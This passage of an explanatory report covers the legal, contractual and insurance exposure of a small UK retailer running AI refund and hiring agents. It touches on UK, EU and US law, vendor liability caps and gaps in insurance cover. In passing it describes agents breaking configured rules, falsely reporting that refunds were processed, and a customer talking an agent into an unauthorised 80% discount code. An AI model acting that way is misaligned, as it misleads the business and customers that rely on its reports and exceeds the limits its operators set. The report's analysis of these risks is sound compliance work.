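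Editing the rule may not fix the problem, because agents often break rules they have been given. If the retailer has reworded the same rule three times, a regulator could fairly ask why it kept editing the text. The CMA's advice about workflows is the more useful half. The retailer could send every disputed refusal to a member of staff, or ask its vendor for a compiled rule. Whatever it changes, it should rerun the failed conversations and keep the results, because the edit alone shows only that it tried to fix the problem.

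The CMA also tells businesses to let customers know when they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. The retailer should put a permanent label on the chat window instead of telling the agent to introduce itself as an AI, because ordinary software displays the label every time.

The CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may order it to compensate customers. A shop with a turnover of £2 million could therefore, in theory, be fined 15% of it. In practice the CMA has mostly pursued bigger firms. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under its new powers and has imposed fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026. Its latest targets include Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline. A shop with 40 staff is more likely to hear from its local trading standards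 office, which enforces the same law through the courts.

### The joint statement and personal agents

The CMA works with three other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO. In March 2026 the forum published a paper on agents in general. Its position, as summarised in JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*, is that an organisation's legal duties stay the same however autonomous its agent is. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that one retail assistant could concern all four regulators at once.

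The four regulators followed this on 30 October with a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It centres on personal agents, which act for consumers, and so adds little to the duties of a shop that runs a customer-service agent. The CMA does not appear to have revised its March guidance at the same time. The guidance's companion page, *Agentic AI and consumers*, records the joint statement but no change to the guidance. In a statement of 24 November, the CMA (2026) still referred to the guidance it had issued "earlier this year".

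The November statement marked the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA. The CMA warned suppliers against terms that surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. For the retailer, the launch matters mainly because some of its refund requests will now come from customers' agents, which can press for a concession far longer than a person would, at almost no cost.

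The FCA's expectations would apply to the retailer only if it did something that needs FCA permission, such as arranging certain kinds of credit. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA called for clear limits on agents and gave firms examples of good and poor practice.

### Personal data

Nearly every conversation with the retailer's agent contains personal data, such as a name, an address or an order history. The ICO warned in October 2026 that companies remain responsible for protecting such data when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Richard Nevinson, an ICO director, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO has also asked for evidence for guidance and a statutory code on agents,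 so its requirements may soon become more specific.

Data protection law is harder than consumer law for a firm with only a written policy to satisfy, because the firm must be able to demonstrate its compliance. Suppose the retailer's agent looks up the wrong order and gives one customer another customer's address. The retailer may have to report this to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It can find the address in the transcript, but it needs the vendor's records of the tool calls to learn whether the agent also opened other people's records, since a rule such as "never share another customer's details" doesn't record what the agent did.

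The same law gives the retailer some leverage over a vendor that handles personal data on its behalf. Their contract must require the vendor to allow audits and to supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance. A small shop may never conduct an audit, but it can cite this duty when it asks for the tool calls from a conversation that went wrong.

UK law also gives people rights when a firm makes a significant decision about them with no meaningful human involvement. The firm must tell them about the decision, let them contest it and provide human intervention if they ask. Rejecting a job application would almost certainly count as significant, while refusing a £30 refund probably wouldn't. Even so, the retailer would lose little by letting customers who are refused a refund reach a member of staff.

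### Which agents are high-risk under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply to the retailer even though it trades from England. The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also covers deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU, which would probably include the retailer if its agent answered a customer in Dublin.

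A "provider" under the Act is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The vendor is normally the provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, and those duties have not started yet. The EU postponed them by amending the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Many web pages still give the old date of August 2026.

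Annex III lists uses rather than kinds of software, so the same model on the same platform can be high-risk for one task and not for another.

| What the retailer uses an agent for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, returns and delivery questions | Probably not | Annex III does not list them |
| Deciding whether a customer's credit is good enough to pay in instalments | Yes | It lists assessments of individuals' creditworthiness |
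| Filtering job applications | Yes | It lists recruitment and selection |
| Allocating warehouse tasks according to how each worker has behaved | Yes | It lists this kind of management of workers |

The Act exempts some systems that do a listed job without materially influencing the outcome, for example by performing a narrow procedural task. A tool that only sorts applications by date might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a hiring agent that ranks applicants by their likely performance would be very unlikely to qualify.

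### What the deployer of a hiring agent must do

Suppose the retailer rents a second agent to screen applicants for its warehouse in Ireland (also invented). From December 2027, Article 26 would require the retailer to follow the provider's instructions for use and to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it does. If the instructions say that a person must review each rejection, the retailer has to build that step into its hiring process. Writing "a manager reviews all rejections" in the agent's prompt would not be enough.

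The retailer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It can do this without engineers, provided the manager it chooses has enough time. If 300 people apply and the manager approves the agent's ranking in ten minutes, the manager has spent an average of two seconds on each applicant. The timestamps on the approvals would give a regulator better evidence of whether any oversight took place than the manager's name and training record.

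Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the retailer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the agent. The obvious danger in hiring is discrimination, which is usually impossible to see in a single case. If 40 of 200 applicants under 40 get an interview but only 10 of 100 older applicants do, the difference is worth investigating. The retailer can make that comparison only if it has the applicants' ages and results. The July amendments widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

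A deployer must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor holds the logs and shows the retailer only transcripts, the retailer may be able to comply while keeping very little. The provider has its own duty to keep the logs it controls, so they should exist, but a retailer that needs them must obtain them before they are deleted.

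The retailer can meet two further duties with clear written notices. It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and it must tell applicants that it is using one to help make decisions about them. A paragraph in the job advertisement would meet the second duty, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* classes as a right of the people affected.

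Explaining a rejection is much harder. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. The retailer's instruction to "reject unsuitable candidates" doesn't explain why a particular applicant was rejected, and if the retailer asked the agent, it would compose its answer after the decision. To give an honest explanation, the retailer needs either fixed criteria that someone can check against the application or a human who made the final decision and can give their reasons.

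A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so the retailer's limit would be 3% of its turnover.

### How an instruction can turn a deployer into a provider

Article 25 makes a deployer take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

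The last of these should worry a firm that governs its agent through written policies, because changing the agent's purpose may require no engineering. A manager at the retailer could open the customer-service agent's settings, attach a folder of CVs and type "Tell me which five of these people to interview." That would put an agent sold for customer service to a use on the high-risk list. It isn't clear how regulators would treat a single experiment. But if the retailer made this a regular practice after December 2027, it could become responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment of a system whose internal workings it has never seen.

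The original provider would normally have to cooperate by supplying information and technical access. But that duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and any careful vendor will say so in its terms. The retailer would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to perform them.

The retailer can easily guard against high-risk uses of the agent by telling its staff which uses are off limits, restricting who can change the agent's settings and keeping job applications out of every folder the agent can search. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so putting the retailer's logo on it does not trigger Article 25.

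### EU duties for ordinary agents

Two of the Act's requirements matter even for a refund agent. One is Article 4, on AI literacy, which means that people who work with AI should understand it well enough to use it sensibly. The article originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. As amended, it requires them to take measures that support literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

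The retailer can do this alone. An afternoon's training and a list of attendees would be reasonable evidence for a firm of its size. The training would be more useful if it covered what agents get wrong, including their false reports of compliance. Staff who know about these errors will check the payment record before telling a customer that the agent has processed a refund.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design AI systems so that people are told they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The retailer should still check that nobody has switched the notice off or hidden it behind a human name and photograph. If the retailer commissioned the agent from an integrator and runs it under its own brand, the retailer might count as the provider and have this duty itself.

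### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent list of duties for businesses that deploy agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made clear that he expects companies to take responsibility for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him in *A view from DC* as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

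That comparison doesn't quite fit the retailer, which tells the tool not to do something that the tool does anyway. The result may well be the same under Section 5, because a statement can be deceptive even if the business never meant to mislead anyone. A written instruction to be accurate would show good intentions, but those are not a defence.

Ferguson's remarks at an event have no legal force, and he opposes new AI legislation for now. His record also suggests some restraint. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. But Rytr was penalised for supplying a tool that other people might misuse, so the case offers little reassurance to a shop whose own agent misleads its customers.

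Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, a columnist, interprets this as creating a de facto federal standard that businesses keep unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the software enforced. No rule requires such logs. If the interpretation proves right, a firm with only a written policy will fall short, because its settings page records what the limit was but not whether anything enforced it.

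The FTC has less power to obtain money than its British counterpart. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC acknowledges that Section 13(b), which it had used for most consumer refunds in fraud cases, does not let it recover money for consumers over Section 5 violations. It has other ways to recover money, but they are slower. For a small shop, a first case would be more likely to end in an order to change its practices, with penalties if it broke the order.

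Some state laws are more specific. In Utah, a business cannot defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. It must also disclose its use of AI when a customer clearly asks. Maine requires businesses to give clear notice when they use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable customer think it was human. A permanent AI label on the chat window should largely satisfy both states' disclosure rules.

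Colorado passed the best-known state law on deployers in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it until June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Deployers will have to tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. As in the EU, the law would cover a hiring agent but not an ordinary refund agent.

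Other states already regulate AI in hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants when they use AI in recruitment, and has prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, while the EU's minimum for logs is six months. A retailer that lets its vendor delete records after six months could therefore violate California's rule while complying with the EU's.

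### The duties applied to the retailer

The last column of the table lists what the retailer could not prove to a sceptical regulator if it had only its written rules, its own paperwork and the transcripts on an ordinary platform account. The rows on hiring assume that the retailer has rented the second agent.

| Duty | Can do alone | Needs the vendor for | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give customers their legal refund rights (UK) | Correct the 30-day rule | A compiled rule that allows for the exceptions | That the agent applied the corrected rule every time |
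| Test before launch (UK) | Write and run test conversations | A realistic preview, and notice of model changes | That the results still hold after an unannounced change |
| Monitor and review (UK) | Read refusals and complaints | A way to find the refusals | That the conversations nobody read were correct |
| Correct faults quickly (UK) | Edit the rule, or send such cases to staff | Repairs to the harness | Why the fault happened |
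| Demonstrate data protection (UK) | Assess the risks and answer customers' requests | Records of which data the agent opened | That the agent opened nothing it shouldn't have |
| Support AI literacy (EU) | Train staff and keep a list | Nothing | Nothing important |
| Disclose that the agent is AI (UK, EU, some US states) | Put a label on the website | A chat window that keeps its notice | Little, if it keeps dated screenshots |
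| Oversee a hiring agent (EU, from December 2027) | Appoint a trained manager with enough time | A way to overrule and stop the agent | That the manager really considered each applicant |
| Keep a hiring agent's logs (EU, from December 2027; California now) | Save whatever it can download | The full logs, before the vendor deletes them | That its copy is complete |
| Explain a rejection (EU, from December 2027; Colorado, from January 2027) | Have a person decide and write down the reasons | A record of what the agent contributed | Why the agent ranked one applicant above another |
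| Perform a provider's duties after a change of purpose (EU, from December 2027) | Avoid them by banning the new use | Technical documents, which the vendor may refuse to supply | That the system meets the Act's requirements |
| Avoid deceiving customers (US) | Correct false statements it finds | An audit trail of permissions and enforced limits | That anything enforced its written limits |

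## How contracts divide the risk between vendor and customer

The retailer depends on its vendor for much of the evidence that a regulator might ask for. After an expensive mistake, it may also need money from the vendor, and their contract determines how much of the loss it can pass on. A small firm's contract is usually just standard terms that someone accepted with a click.

Suppose the retailer's agent can create discount codes. One Friday evening a customer talks it into a code for 80% off, despite the rule "Promise nothing our terms do not offer", and posts the code on a bargain-hunting forum. By the time anyone notices, the warehouse has dispatched 5,000 orders, and the retailer has lost £80 on each after paying for the goods and delivery. It has lost £400,000 in total, and it pays the vendor £24,000 a year. (All of these figures are assumptions.)

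Vendors' contracts often contain a liability cap, a clause that limits what the customer can recover, for example to a year's fees. Under that cap the retailer would recover £24,000 at most and bear the other £376,000. To recover anything, it would have to show that the vendor had broken the contract.

### What the standard terms promise

The retailer usually has no contract with the model developer. Molin AI's *Terms of Service*, for example, let the vendor send its customers' inputs to outside model providers, which generate the answers. The developer's terms still affect the retailer, because a vendor that can recover little from the developer has less reason to promise much to its own customers.

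*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* still contained this cap in November 2026. OpenAI's business terms, now dated 1 January 2026, still limit liability to what the customer paid in the past twelve months, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* in ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms. The archive had recorded no change by 21 October. The table compares Anthropic's terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, which has the same exceptions as those quoted in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

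| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about how the service performs | None; the customer takes it "as is" | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's bills |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with a few exceptions |
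| Outsiders' claims the developer pays for | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer pays for | Those about its inputs or prohibited uses | Those about its applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement |

The wording of the cap matters most in the first months. Both companies base the cap on fees already paid, so if the retailer's vendor used the same clause and billed monthly, its liability for a disaster in the second month would be capped at £4,000. An agent is probably riskiest in those early months, because nobody has yet seen how it handles real customers.

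OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, so the customer's protection depends on how the documentation describes the service. If a vendor made the same promise but warned, as Intercom does, that its agent can skip a correctly configured rule, an agent that skipped the retailer's rule on discounts would be working as documented. The retailer could prove that the agent skipped the rule without proving that the vendor breached the contract. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) also defines the service by its documentation, which Salesforce can update. Customers who accept the agreement also agree that their purchases don't depend on the company's public statements about future features.

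An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Neither developer's indemnity would cover a claim over a broken promise, a scald or a biased rejection, because both are limited to intellectual property. The customer's indemnity to OpenAI is much wider. If somebody sued OpenAI over advice from a vendor's shopping agent, the vendor would have to pay, with no upper limit on the amount, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. This exception applies equally to both sides, but it mainly benefits the developer, because most claims about an agent's conduct have nothing to do with intellectual property. A retailer whose vendor has copied this clause could owe the vendor an unlimited amount but recover only £24,000.

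### Responsibility for the instructions

The terms also make the customer responsible for how it sets up the agent. Under the section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the customer decides what "access, authority, and instructions" to give agents and is responsible for what they do, including any payments they make. The customer must also set limits and provide oversight suited to the task. The Hamm court reasoned similarly about the beauty clinic's chatbot.

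Intercom makes its customers responsible for Fin's guidance and instructions, even when they use an Intercom template or let AI write the text. They must also test Fin before it goes live. Intercom's *Terms & Policies* forbids customers to change an AI product's purpose in a way that could make it high-risk under AI law. A shop that used Fin to screen job applications would therefore breach its contract and take on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act.

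Anthropic requires its business customers to tell their users not to rely on the AI's factual statements without checking them. Google similarly argued in a Munich court that users should check such statements themselves, and it lost. A business may therefore have to display a warning that satisfies its supplier but does little to protect the business against claims from users who read it.

This would matter less if vendors also promised that the agent would follow instructions, but their promises cover other things. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* sets a target for the share of time that its AI agent is available. If Intercom misses the target two months in a row, the customer's only remedy is to leave and get a refund of prepaid fees. An agent that gave out 80% discounts all weekend would still count as available. Even this promise is uncertain, because Intercom's terms also exclude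 AI products from all service level agreements.

Customers have little right to inspect or test the vendor's systems. OpenAI will supply an independent audit report once a year on request, but it covers security, and a secure system's agents can still break refund rules. Salesforce forbids customers from accessing its services to monitor their "availability, performance or functionality". The ban is presumably aimed at competitors, but read literally, it would also stop the retailer from doing the testing and monitoring that the UK's consumer regulator expects. The retailer should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it permits such tests before relying on them as evidence.

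Notice of changes is equally limited. OpenAI promises to notify its customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. A new model that solves more problems but exceeds the £200 limit more often would be unlikely to count as reduced functionality. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms, but that clause doesn't cover changes to its models. In both cases the notice goes to the vendor, which may not tell the retailer.

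### Whether an English court would enforce the cap

A liability cap in a contract is not necessarily valid. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that contracts on its own written standard terms can rely on a limit to its liability for breach only if it proves that the limit is reasonable. When a clause sets a maximum sum, the court considers what the business could afford to pay and whether it could have insured itself.

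In the closest precedent, the computer company ICL supplied a program that overstated the population of St Albans, so the council set its local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the cap was unreasonable, although it reduced the damages. ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the council had had little choice. In 2001, however, the same court upheld a cap set at the price of a software system, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal.

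A retailer with 40 staff that clicked "I agree" looks more like the council. Its best argument against the bad terms is that it was too weak to negotiate better ones. But the vendor could reply that it charged only £24,000 and that the retailer could have disconnected the discount tool in a few minutes. The outcome would be hard to predict, and the retailer might never get to an English court. British customers of Anthropic, for example, contract under Irish law and must take disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin, where the Act might not apply.

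Here is how the £400,000 loss would fall in different cases, assuming that the whole loss is of a kind the contract lets the retailer claim:

| What happens | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer can't prove a breach | £0 | £400,000 |
| It proves one in the second month, having paid monthly | £4,000 | £396,000 |
| It proves one after a full year | £24,000 | £376,000 |
| It proves one, and the contract has a cap of five times the yearly fees for agents' actions | £120,000 | £280,000 |
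| It proves one, and a court rejects the cap | Up to £400,000 | The rest |

### Arguing about the cause

The vendor in this case can defend itself on several grounds. The retailer's rule on promises doesn't mention discount codes. Another of its rules required the agent to offer goodwill credit for reasonable complaints and set no maximum, and the agent made its offer after the customer complained. The retailer, or its integrator, had also given the agent a tool that could create discount codes of any size that any number of people could use.

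The retailer would answer that no sensible reader could take "goodwill credit" to mean 80% off for everyone online. It is surely right about what its policy means, but the vendor never promised to make the agent follow that policy. The vendor's obligations are in the contract and the documentation.

Salesforce promises that its AI features will process customers' data only "in accordance with Customer's documented instructions". A retailer could argue that its four rules are documented instructions, so an agent that breaks them puts Salesforce in breach of contract. But the phrase comes from data protection law, and a court would probably read it as a limit on what Salesforce may do with the data. The argument would be stronger if the agent had disclosed someone's address than if it had wrongly given a discount.

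Suppose the retailer gets past this and only the cause is in dispute. At least three explanations are plausible: the harness left the rule out of the text it sent to the model, the model received the rule but did not follow it, or the wording of the rules allowed the discount. The first two point to the vendor or the model developer, and the third to the retailer. Telling them apart requires the exact text the model received just before it created the code, which the vendor holds. Repeating the conversation proves little, because the model's answers vary and the vendor may have changed the model since.

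In an English court each side normally has to disclose relevant documents, including those that help its opponent. But the retailer would have to start a claim first, and the records would have to survive until then. If the retailer cancels its account, it may lose some of its own evidence, because Salesforce lets a departing customer export its data for 30 days and has no duty to keep it after that. The retailer should therefore export all its data before it complains.

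The cap also makes investigation uneconomic. Suppose an expert's report costs £15,000 and gives the retailer an even chance of proving its case. If £400,000 is at stake, the report is worth buying. With a cap of £24,000, the retailer would be paying £15,000 for an expected £12,000, before legal fees. So a vendor with a low cap may never have to explain what went wrong, even when it was at fault.

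Contracts could put the burden of proof on the vendor. *Holding Agents Accountable* proposes a scheme in which an agent's provider deposits money to back specific promises. If a user alleges a breach and the provider doesn't produce matching records within three days, the user wins. The scheme runs on a blockchain, but an ordinary contract could include the same rule. A vendor that keeps good records would risk little by agreeing to it.

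### The case for caps

Vendors have good reasons for limiting their liability. The most familiar is that the fee is small compared with what a customer might lose. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* describes the vendors' position that unlimited liability for an AI error is hard to reconcile with what they charge, particularly when the damage appears long after delivery. A vendor also can't know how each customer uses its product. The same £24,000 agent could approve £10 refunds for one shop and £10,000 refunds for another.

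The retailer can answer both points. If one customer in 200 had a £400,000 loss each year, full liability would cost the vendor an average of £2,000 per customer, or about 8% of the fee (again with assumed figures). The retailer might willingly pay that, since a £400,000 loss could close it down. If uses differ, the vendor could charge more for agents that can pay out more. It can see which tools each customer has connected, so it has some information about how each agent is used.

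The argument that many customers could suffer a loss at once is harder to answer, because a vendor that may have to pay them all in the same week can't rely on an average cost per customer. About 8,000 companies use Fin, according to The AI Economy's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026). If a single faulty update cost every customer of a vendor that size £400,000, the vendor would owe £3.2 billion without liability caps, or £192 million with a cap of £24,000 per customer.

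A shop that could recover all its losses from the vendor would also have less reason to disconnect a dangerous tool, and the fees of careful shops would help cover the losses of careless ones.

These arguments justify a limit, but not one set at a year's fees. A fee depends on what the service costs and what customers will pay for it, and has little to do with how much damage the agent can do. A vendor worried about a general failure could instead limit the total it pays to all customers for each incident. With an assumed limit of £20 million per incident, a retailer that was the only customer affected would recover its full £400,000 loss. If all 8,000 customers were affected together, each would get £2,500, less than under a cap of a year's fees. That seems a fair trade for a small firm, which is more likely to be ruined by a failure that affects it alone than by a general one, which the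 vendor has strong reasons to prevent, but some customers would disagree.

Companies outside AI also cap their liability. ConductAtlas finds clauses of this general type on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, which include the retailer Target, although its category is broad. There are more specific percentages for how many AI vendors cap their liability and how many guarantee legal compliance, but they are too poorly sourced to use. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring, 2025) attributes them to an unnamed study. The website State of AI credits them to TermScout and Stanford CodeX, and interprets the compliance figure as counting guarantees that a product matches its documentation, which is a very different promise from guaranteeing that it complies with the law.

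### What companies tell investors

AI companies describe the same risk differently to their shareholders. Microsoft, which sells AI models and tools for building agents, has warned in its annual reports since 2018 that problems with AI could expose it to liability. More recent reports extend the warning to poor development or deployment by others, which would include customers who configure an agent badly. The warnings are general and include no estimate of what such claims might cost.

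Such a warning is compatible with terms that make the customer responsible for everything its agent does. Companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, and a contract binds only the parties to it. The retailer may have agreed to a cap of £24,000, but neither a guest scalded by a kettle nor a regulator has. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety. The case is about OpenAI's own conduct rather than a customer's agent, but no clause in a customer agreement could cap OpenAI's liability to the state.

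So when a vendor warns its investors about liability, it is mostly warning them about claims from outsiders, because its terms already deal with most of the risk from its own customers. The retailer could cite the warning as evidence that the vendor foresaw this kind of harm, but it would still need to prove a breach.

### What law firms propose

Lawyers who advise on AI contracts broadly agree that each party should bear the risks it controls. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests making the vendor responsible for producing what the contract specifies and the customer responsible for the data and instructions it supplies. Ordinary defects would stay under the general liability cap, with repair as the first remedy, while risks such as data protection or regulatory violations could have separate or higher caps.

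This is sensible for software or a market report, but it works less well for an agent governed by written rules. The retailer's four rules are instructions it supplied, so the vendor could blame them for almost any failure. The retailer controls the wording of a rule, the vendor controls whether the rule reaches the model, and neither controls what the model then does with it. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), which covers contracts with integrators, starts from the same principle but acknowledges that it will often be difficult to apply, since many causes of failure are outside any one party's complete control.

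Mayer Brown discusses "super caps", which are higher liability limits for certain kinds of loss, and recommends indemnities that cover an agent's actions, because the usual ones may not. It says the contract should also define what actions the agent may take and who can suspend it. The customer should have access to logs, prompts, tool-use records and the model's identity during the contract and for some time after it ends. Before paying, the customer should test the agent on an agreed set of cases and judge the results statistically, because one successful run proves little.

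A statistical test needs careful drafting. If the parties allow at most five breaches in 500 test conversations, a rate of 1%, an agent whose true rate is exactly 1% would fail about 38% of the time, so an integrator would want a looser threshold or a bigger test. An agent with twice the permitted rate would still pass about 7% of the time. The test also counts breaches but doesn't measure how serious they are, so an agent that broke a rule in only one conversation in 200 could pass even if that breach was creating the 80% code.

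Mayer Brown suggests measuring agents' performance by the share of tasks completed, how often a human has to take over, how often work needs redoing and how reliably the agent uses its tools. None of these directly counts broken rules. An integrator paid for high completion and few handovers would have a reason to tell the agent to finish every task, and in Lee and colleagues' tests that instruction made agents break more rules. A firm that adopts these measures should add a violation rate.

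### What a small buyer can obtain

Most of these terms are for companies with lawyers and large budgets. Morgan Lewis acknowledges that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, and that mainly "sophisticated customers" are asking for better terms. When Intercom opened Fin to outside developers, it accepted only those spending at least $250,000 with the company, according to The AI Economy. That is several times the £24,000 the retailer pays its vendor. A company of Intercom's size is unlikely to rewrite its liability clause for such a small customer.

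The retailer is more likely to get terms that cost the vendor almost nothing. It can ask for an email whenever the model changes, a way to download tool calls along with transcripts, and written permission to test its own agent. It should ask before signing and compare vendors' answers. If two agents perform about equally well, it is worth paying more for the one whose vendor supplies full records, because without them the retailer may be unable to make a claim, even under a generous liability cap.

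It has more bargaining power with its integrator, which may be a small local firm that writes a contract for each job. There the retailer could obtain a promise about results, such as this one:

> No refund above £200 will leave the payment system without a manager's approval. The integrator will repay any that does, up to £50,000 a year.

(The £50,000 is an assumed figure.) Under this clause, the payment and approval records settle whether the integrator owes the money, so nobody has to work out whether the model misread a rule or the harness dropped it. The integrator can make this promise because it can enforce the limit in ordinary code, and the promise gives it a strong reason to do so. A similar clause could have limited the discount codes to 10% and one use each, in which case the forum post would have cost the retailer nothing.

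Only objective rules can become promises like this. An integrator could guarantee a maximum goodwill payment, but none would guarantee that an agent will offer goodwill only when a complaint is reasonable. A two-person company may also be unable to pay £50,000, so the retailer should check whether the company has insurance that would cover the promise. The retailer should also check its own insurance, because it could have to bear the whole £400,000 after a failure that no such clause covers.

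## What insurance covers and what insurers ask

If the retailer can't recover its £400,000 from the vendor, it can turn to its insurers. It probably has several insurance policies, but each was written for a particular kind of accident, and none clearly covers a mistake an agent makes while doing its job.

### How ordinary policies respond

Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, but the retailer lost its own money when it sold goods at 80% off, and the customers who bought them have no complaint. If the retailer had cancelled the orders, some customers might have sued, and liability insurance might have applied. But many policies exclude sums that a business owes only because it promised to pay them.

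| Type of insurance | What it usually covers | Why the agent's mistake fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| General liability ("public liability" in the UK) | Injury and property damage; American versions add harms such as defamation | A wrongly refused refund or a broken promise causes only financial loss |
| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from careless professional work | Selling kettles is not a professional service, and many shops don't buy this cover |
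| Cyber | Break-ins, data breaches, ransomware | Nobody broke in; the agent used a tool it was allowed to use |
| Directors' liability | Claims against the people who run the company | A customer would normally sue the shop |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | The agent is not an employee, and the customer may simply have asked for a discount |

Some mistakes are more likely to be covered. General liability insurance would normally cover a claim if the agent's advice about a cracked kettle led to a scald, and cyber insurance might if the agent disclosed customers' addresses. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that firms with errors-and-omissions cover, a form of professional liability insurance, may be able to claim for some wrong answers from chatbots. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that cover usually depends on the kind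 of claim, not the technology. For example, if the retailer's hiring agent discriminated against an applicant, the applicant's claim would come under employment practices insurance, if the retailer had any.

Insurers use the term "silent AI" for AI risks that a policy neither includes nor excludes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and would benefit if insurers and their customers became alarmed. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

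The 90% figure is also hard to trust because the same report quotes the view that many insurers' portfolio managers "don't know how exposed they are", having never asked their customers about AI. The report contrasts two surveys. In one, nearly half of Lloyd's of London underwriters said their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. But a business can manage its AI adequately without a mature way of governing agents, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The report's basic point, that most policies were written without agents in mind, doesn't depend on either number.

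### The exclusions of January 2026

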